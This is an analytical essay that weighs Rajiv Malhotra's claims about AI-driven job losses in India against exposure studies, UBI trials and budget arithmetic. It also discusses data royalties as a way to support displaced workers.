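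The number of Industrial Training Institutes in India, which teach trades, has nearly quadrupled since the 2010s, but most of the growth came from private providers and quality has fallen. NITI Aayog's *Reimaging Skilling for Viksit Bharat 2047* (2026) proposes lifelong training, more apprenticeships and better career guidance. These aims are sensible, but Malhotra's question was about who would pay for the training.

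Malhotra also complains that most reports on AI in India survey executives with leading questions, borrow their conclusions from the West and treat the poorest 500 million Indians as an afterthought. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) largely supports his first point, since much of its evidence comes from employers and vendors, and it warns that India has little rigorous research on which skills AI is replacing. Digital Planet's *The topography of AI onslaught*, from Tufts University, also calls for a map of India's vulnerable jobs. But several researchers have now applied measures of exposure to AI to the government's survey, which includes farmhands and street sellers, and their results do not fit easily with Malhotra's argument.

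### The least educated are the least exposed

*The Privilege of Exposure* (Mishra, 2026) applied three indices of AI exposure to the occupations of 449,000 employed Indians in the 2025 survey. Two rely on American job descriptions. The third, from the International Labour Organization (ILO), scores the tasks in an international list of occupations, using Polish task data, surveys of workers and expert judgement. All three gave similar results. About 55 percent of India's workers are in farm or elementary occupations, such as cleaning and construction labour, which have almost no exposure. Only about 4 percent of all workers are in the ILO's two highest exposure groups, compared with 17 percent of working graduates.

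Exposure alone does not show whether AI will replace a worker or make them more productive. *GenAI and the Future of Work in India* (Mehta, Awasthi and Mehta, 2026) therefore sorts Indian jobs into manual, augmentable and automatable groups. The World Bank makes a similar distinction for South Asia. It classes an occupation as exposed if its score is above the median for all occupations, then considers how much the job depends on personal contact, responsibility and expert judgement. By this method, 22 percent of jobs are exposed. These comprise 15 percent in which people are likely to remain essential and 7 percent at greater risk, including call-centre agents and some programmers. In a newer report, summarized by Business Today (2026), the World Bank estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2 percent in rich ones.

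Those two estimates imply that 22 to 34 million of India's roughly 490 million workers have jobs exposed to automation. If all of those jobs disappeared over ten years, India would lose 2.2 to 3.4 million a year, equal to about 40 to 60 percent of the wage jobs it has been adding annually outside farming. This assumption is deliberately harsh, because exposed jobs won't necessarily disappear and some of the workers would find other jobs. But models have improved enormously since researchers devised most of these indices, so the automatable share may now be higher.

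Malhotra therefore seems to have the order of job losses backwards. He expected the poorly educated to lose their jobs first, but language models are much better at a clerk's work than at a bricklayer's. The World Bank finds that job listings in the occupations most exposed to AI and most replaceable by it have fallen by about 20 percent relative to others since the release of ChatGPT. The workers it considers vulnerable, who are neither the elite nor the poorest, are young and moderately educated and work in fields such as business services and IT.

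Employment has not yet shown the same damage. Ahmed and colleagues found that the share of working-age people employed in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by 0.6 percentage points between 2018–19 and 2025, and that India added 2.4 million software, database and network professionals. The share in the least exposed fifth rose by 1.2 to 1.6 points, while moderately exposed occupations hardly grew. Most of that period came before ChatGPT, so the figures are a weak test of AI's effect.

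Low exposure to AI can reflect disadvantage in the job market. Mishra finds that a quarter of employed graduates from the Scheduled Castes, the groups once treated as untouchable, work in farm or elementary jobs, compared with an eighth of upper-caste graduates. Graduates in such jobs are less exposed because they do not hold the desk jobs that AI could take. In Mishra's words, a graduate carrying bricks "has been displaced by something older". If AI raises the pay of well-placed professionals, these labourers will not share in it, which supports Malhotra's broader fear that a privileged minority will collect the gains.

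Malhotra could also reply that he meant robots as well as chatbots. The indices mostly measure software that handles language, images and code, so they are weak evidence that jobs are safe from a cheap machine that can lay bricks. But a robot has to be extremely cheap to compete with an Indian manual labourer earning ₹300 or ₹400 a day.

### When office salaries disappear

AI can harm poorer workers without doing any of their tasks. The 22 percent of South Asian jobs exposed to AI account for 42 percent of wage earnings, and the people in these jobs pay for drivers, cooks, restaurant meals and new flats. Suppose a programmer earns ₹100,000 a month and spends ₹20,000 of it on local services. The median service or sales worker earns ₹328 a day, or about ₹8,500 for a month of 26 working days. If the programmer loses the job and stops this spending, local services lose enough money each month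 to pay more than two such workers.

The loss is worse when the work is for export. If an Indian bank replaces clerks with AI, the savings go to its owners or customers, many of whom will spend the money in India. But if an outsourcing firm cuts its price to an American bank, much of the saving leaves the country. Displaced office workers may also take lower-level jobs and hold down wages in them, a danger Ahmed and colleagues raise for people with medium skills.

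This indirect route supports part of Malhotra's argument about the poor, though he does not mention it in these passages. It can also benefit the poor, because Indian professionals will hire more help if AI keeps raising their pay. Their median real wage rose by 22.6 percent between 2018–19 and 2025, while the wages of technicians and associate professionals fell by about 20 percent.

### Bernstein's warning and the case for older causes

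Analysts Venugopal Garre and Nikhil Arela of the brokerage Bernstein made the most alarming version of the argument in March 2025, writing that AI "threatens to erode all the advantages of India's rich demographic dividend", according to Slashdot's *Labor Arbitrage RIP* (2025). India's growth forecasts assume that some 500 million people now aged 5 to 24 will find productive work over the next two decades. Because AI subscriptions cost a fraction of an entry-level engineer's pay, Garre and Arela warned of a potential "doomsday scenario" for the $350 billion service export sector, which employs more than 10 million people, mostly in the top quarter of Indian incomes.

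Ten million is small beside 500 million. Service exports were never going to employ most of that generation, so losing them would not destroy "all" of the dividend. But it would remove one of the few ways for a young Indian from a modest background to enter the middle class. India would also lose the foreign earnings and local spending that the sector brings.

Abraham told Vaishnav that AI is "not our most immediate threat" because computer services and high-end manufacturing together employ less than 10 to 15 percent of workers. Unemployment among young graduates was already around 35 percent in 1983, and she found a 1969 book on its causes. The rate has changed little since the 1980s, but the number of graduates has grown enormously. Rediff's *SCARY! India's Graduates Face Job Crunch* (2026) reports that graduates made up 67 percent of unemployed youth in 2023, up from 46 percent in 2017.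 Most of that rise must have come before AI could have had much effect.

The missing jobs are largely in factories. Manufacturing added only about 16 million workers in seven years, and Abraham says India is far from the East Asian model, in which factories hired huge numbers of young women. The World Bank partly blames trade policy. South Asian manufacturers pay tariffs on components and raw materials that are more than double those in other developing economies, which makes it harder for them to compete abroad. Lower tariffs could help whatever happens with AI.

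*AI won’t create India’s jobs crisis, but it could deepen it* (2026), by Ashoka researchers at the Isaac Centre for Public Policy, takes a position between Abraham's and Malhotra's. That position fits the evidence better than the view that India's young population is a burden. India's surplus of young workers comes from decades of weak demand for their labour, and AI now threatens some of the office jobs that the most educated of them hoped for.

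But the factory remedy works only if factories still need people. Malhotra predicts that automation "will eliminate most low-level factory jobs". If he is right, India could cut tariffs, attract manufacturers and still employ far fewer people in factories than East Asia did. In the Ashoka study, Indian manufacturing ranks among the industries least exposed to AI, but those rankings do not measure what robots can do.

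## Why Malhotra distrusts paying people not to work

If neither outsourcing firms nor factories can employ India's young people, the government could give them money instead. The best-known proposal is a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone, with no work requirement or means test. Some people building AI favour something like it. Sam Altman of OpenAI wants people to own a share of the productivity AI generates, according to *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi, 2026), which was written for a network that supports UBI. Elon Musk wants governments to fund a "universal high income".

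Malhotra attacks the idea of guaranteeing unemployed people their basic needs, and the hope that the rich will pay for it. He therefore seems to oppose universal basic income (UBI), but this is an inference. The term does not appear in the book excerpts on his website or in BeerBiceps' *A Cyber World War Is Coming*, a summary of a podcast in which he says "rich and powerful men" will control AI.

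### From guaranteed support to "happy morons"

In a passage called "The Crash of Civilization", Malhotra criticizes unnamed thinkers who want to separate work from social status, so that people without jobs would keep their dignity while society met their needs. An essay in Prospect, a British magazine, takes roughly this position. It argues that taking part in society has long depended on a willingness to do paid work, and that this must change if such work disappears. Malhotra thinks arguments of this kind prepare people to accept mass unemployment. He expects four things to follow:

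1. Work loses its social standing, and life without a job comes to seem normal or even desirable.
2. People accept support and entertainment "as a gift", glad that they no longer have to work or make choices.
3. Digital platforms learn what each person enjoys and supply it, which makes people more passive.
4. A small number of "artificially augmented superhumans" become the new elite and control everyone else.

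The third step relies on what Malhotra calls "moronization", the dumbing down of large parts of humanity. He says that constant online searching weakens people's memories and shortens their attention spans, while social media makes their self-esteem depend on likes and followers. The platforms build a predictive model of each user and offer whatever will keep them hooked. The result is "happy morons" living in "digital slavery". In a review of *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Power*, Teich says "digital slavery" goes "a bit far", but that Malhotra describes well the risk of a few people manipulating the many.

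Malhotra's account of passivity does not depend on a UBI, because it describes people who use social media now, many of whom have jobs. If platforms make people passive, a job protects them only by keeping them busy for part of the day. He gives no evidence that unemployed people become more passive when they have a secure income.

Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the Indian software company Zoho, also dislikes the idea of people living on handouts. Rediff's *Sridhar Vembu Calls Universal Basic Income 'Dystopian'* (2026) reports that he thinks people will always have plenty to do caring for others, looking after nature, and pursuing culture and spirituality. His view is more hopeful than Malhotra's, but much of that work pays badly or not at all. Someone who spends all day looking after a sick parent still needs money for food, so Vembu's argument could equally support a basic income.

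Malhotra makes three claims that need different evidence: that recipients stop working, that they lose their independence to whoever pays them, and that the rich will not fund the payments.

### Whether recipients stop working

Several trials have tested how people respond to unconditional cash. From 2011, the Self-Employed Women's Association, an Indian trade union for informal workers, paid every resident of eight villages in Madhya Pradesh and compared those villages with twelve that received nothing. Each adult got ₹200 a month, later ₹300, and each child half as much. Davala, Jhabvala and colleagues report in *Basic Income* (2015) that people worked more, and many cut back on casual labour to spend more time on their own farms. These findings call for some caution because supporters of basic income ran the trial.

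The largest trial is in Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly is paying adults about 75 US cents a day. It divided 295 villages at random into four groups. People in 44 villages will receive the money for twelve years, those in 80 received it for two years, those in 71 got about $500 at once, and those in the other 100 got nothing. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues found in 2023 that after about two years the payments had not reduced the total amount of work. People had moved from wage jobs to their own small businesses. The twelve-year group is especially useful because people in a short trial know the money will soon stop, and may keep their jobs only for that reason.

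People given a guaranteed income in an American trial did work less. King's College London's *From innovation to inequality* notes Altman's involvement in OpenResearch, which ran the trial in Texas and Illinois from 2020 to 2023. It gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that those who got $1,000 worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group. They also earned at least $1,500 a year less, not counting the payments, and used most of the extra time for leisure.

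The contrast makes sense because a poor farmer often lacks the money to buy seeds or a goat, so cash can make more work worthwhile, while an American employee is more likely to use it to take some time off. But few people stopped working even when they received $1,000 a month. In an earlier article, *Universal Basic Income Is Coming. AI Forced the Conversation* (2026), Mureithi draws a similar conclusion from a trial in Stockton, California, and from Alaska, which pays its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth.

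These results count against the idea that a modest payment makes people idle, but we can learn little from them about the society Malhotra fears. Everyone in the trials could still look for a job, and most of their neighbours had one. Their wages, habits and sense of what a respectable adult does all came from an economy that needed workers. Tao Lin, a researcher at Anthropic, has warned that almost everyone could be permanently unemployable and living on welfare, with superhuman AI arriving by the end of 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Own AI Safety Researcher Warns Almost All Humans Will Become* (2026). In that world almost nobody could choose between a job and a payment. The important question would be how people spent their days, and trials can't answer it because they can't take away a whole country's jobs.

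The optimists' answer is equally untested. In *Why UBI won't save us from AI*, a discussion with GiveDirectly's staff, the journalist Kelsey Piper recalls that people used to imagine a good outcome in which society shared out the new wealth and everyone spent their time as they liked.

### Who controls the payment

In *AI, universal basic income, and power*, Bélisle-Pipon (2025) calls the way technology leaders talk about UBI "symbolic violence", the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term for domination that people accept because it seems natural or even kind. Someone who loses a job to AI might feel grateful for a monthly payment and stop asking why a few companies own the machines. Malhotra expresses much the same worry when he remarks that people will accept their support as a gift.

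Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI argues for a "universal basic provision", which Arab News describes as treating access to powerful AI systems and digital services almost as an entitlement. People who received this instead of money would depend on the platforms that Malhotra distrusts, whereas they could at least spend cash elsewhere.

Supporters of UBI reply that the poor already depend on other people and that unconditional cash would make them freer. In 2016 the Carnegie Endowment summarized a version of this argument for India. Subsidized food often runs short or fails to reach the poor, and politicians trade welfare benefits for support. If everyone received the same sum, officials would have fewer favours to hand out. Cash can also make workers less dependent on their employers. The villagers in Madhya Pradesh who left casual labour to work their own fields had become more independent,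 even though they did not have to earn the money they were given.

Both arguments can be right. A UBI would make a villager less dependent on the local official and landlord but more dependent on the government that sets the payment. That government may later cut it, as Alaska's governor did in 2016 when he roughly halved the state's dividend to save money. People who live on a UBI could not strike against a cut, as workers can, because they have no labour to withhold.

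People paid not to work would still have votes, though. Pensioners also live on regular payments without working, and in many democracies politicians are afraid to cut pensions because so many older people vote. Malhotra could reply that platforms will by then have learned to steer voters as well as shoppers. But in that case the danger comes from the platforms, and refusing to support the unemployed would leave them poorer and just as easy to manipulate.

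### What India could afford

Malhotra complains that reports on AI and jobs leave the solution to "some unnamed billionaires". He calls the redistribution of wealth through taxation "at best, idealistic", because the rich are greedy and nobody has explained how to change them. This confuses tax with charity, which depends on generosity. Governments collect taxes from greedy people every year. His objection would be stronger if it were about timing. According to a 2025 commentary in Addis Fortune, also carried by Arab News, sharing the gains from AI may prove very hard once a few people have secured vast fortunes, presumably because they could use their wealth to resist.

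His two passages also conflict. If the rich will not pay, nobody will feed and entertain the jobless masses he describes. He could resolve this by supposing that the elite will pay out of self-interest, since they might well want to avoid unrest. Banerjea's *Tech Leaders Discussion on Rajiv Malhotra's AI Book* reports Malhotra's prediction that a new equilibrium may take 25 to 50 years to reach, with unrest that could turn violent in the meantime.

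For India the more immediate problem is arithmetic. A payment of ₹1,000 a month to 1.4 billion people would cost

₹1,000 × 12 × 1.4 billion = ₹16.8 trillion a year.

The payment would take nearly a third of the roughly ₹53.5 trillion in total spending planned in the 2026–27 Union budget, and well over half of the central government's own tax revenue. The government could recover some of the money by taxing it back from people who don't need it. But ₹1,000 is only about three days' earnings for a self-employed farmer. Paying each of India's roughly one billion adults ₹8,500 a month, about what the median service worker earns, would cost ₹102 trillion, nearly twice the budget.

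India therefore cannot afford to pay its people enough to stop working. The fed and entertained population Malhotra describes would be possible only if AI first made the country, or whoever was paying, far richer.

Supporting only those who lose their jobs would be much cheaper. If all 22 to 34 million Indians in jobs exposed to automation lost their work, paying each of them ₹8,500 a month would cost ₹2.2 to 3.5 trillion a year, or 4 to 7 percent of the budget. But officials would have to decide who had lost a job to AI rather than for some other reason, which would give them back the power over individuals that a universal payment removes.

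The government has considered a basic income before. Labroo, in *Could AI usher in the advent of Universal Basic Income for India?*, points to a proposal in the Economic Survey for 2016–17, the finance ministry's annual review of the economy. The Survey discussed paying three-quarters of the population ₹7,620 a year, or ₹635 a month, at an estimated cost of 4.9 percent of GDP. The proposal's main aims were to reduce poverty and to replace subsidies that often missed the poor.

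In 2019 Rahul Gandhi, then leader of the opposition Congress party, promised a guaranteed minimum income for the poorest families and lost the election. Khar (2026), in *From NYAY to AI*, writes that AI and slow job growth have brought the idea back, although the ruling alliance opposes a universal basic income. Some states have begun paying cash to particular groups. Tamil Nadu gives ₹1,000 a month to more than 13 million women, which costs about ₹156 billion a year, less than 1 percent of what it would cost to pay every Indian the same amount.

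The Indian press is divided on income support. A speech in The Wire's *GDP, Employment, Income* argues for monthly payments because India's problem is as much low incomes as missing jobs. Swarajya's *We are entering a future with less jobs and less poverty* argues that governments can raise enough money to prevent mass poverty even if they cannot create work. Outlook India's *AI job losses and India's middle class* calls it "intellectually lazy and dishonest" to think a basic income would cure the discontent that mass unemployment brings. Swarajya and Outlook may both be right, because a payment that prevents hunger would not cover a laid-off programmer's home loan.

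Malhotra's concern about digital colonization is a stronger objection than his remarks on greed. Mureithi describes an "automation dividend", a tax on the productivity gains from AI that would help pay for an income floor. Such a tax works best in countries where the gains appear, but much of the gain from AI in Indian outsourcing goes to foreign clients, whom India cannot easily tax. Counterview (2025) reports a similar warning from Gill, a Marxian writer, that countries that rely on outsourced work may lack the surplus to fund a UBI or even unemployment benefits.

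### Payment for data

Malhotra has a proposal that could bring people money without a job. He described it in a 2021 interview with Abhivardhan and Bhattacharyya, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Power*. If a drug company isolates and patents the active molecule in a plant that an Amazon community has long used to treat a disease, he says, the community can claim a percentage even though it never held a patent. He argues that data is the raw material for algorithms just as the plant is for the drug, and that India's data is especially valuable because its people are diverse in genetics, language, culture and income. He would rather not give foreigners the data at all, and suggests that Indian universities compete for contracts to study it.

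A recent case shows where such payments might work. Datta (2026), in *The hidden cost of India's AI boom*, describes technicians at a textile factory in Nagpur who wear recording devices while they work, and women at another factory in Tamil Nadu whose smart glasses film their hands as they pack. Chinese and American companies want this kind of data to train humanoid robots. The workers who supply it are easy to identify, and the robots may one day take their jobs. Unlike a wage for wearing the glasses, a royalty on each robot would still pay them after the factory stopped needing them.

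Most data is much harder to trace. A chemist can point to the molecule that came from a plant, but a language model learns from billions of documents, and no single village's contribution makes a noticeable difference. In the same interview, on his website, Malhotra similarly says that nobody can show exactly how an algorithm reached a decision, because it has learned from so many examples. The people who produce the most data also may not be the ones who lose their jobs.

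Supporting the 22 to 34 million workers in exposed jobs would also cost a daunting $25 to 39 billion a year, at 90 rupees to the dollar. To cover this with a 5 percent royalty, companies would need annual sales of $500 to 770 billion from products that owed their value to Indian data. Data payments might help particular groups, such as the textile workers, but they could not replace the wages of everyone AI might displace.

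Royalties would partly answer Malhotra's objection to dependence, because people would be paid for something they own and could demand the money as a right, which a court could enforce. But the money would still come from foreign technology companies, and some organization would have to negotiate for each community and divide the proceeds, much as the contractor does for the labourers from Bihar. People would also earn more by letting companies record more of their lives, and the platforms use those recordings to learn how to keep them hooked.
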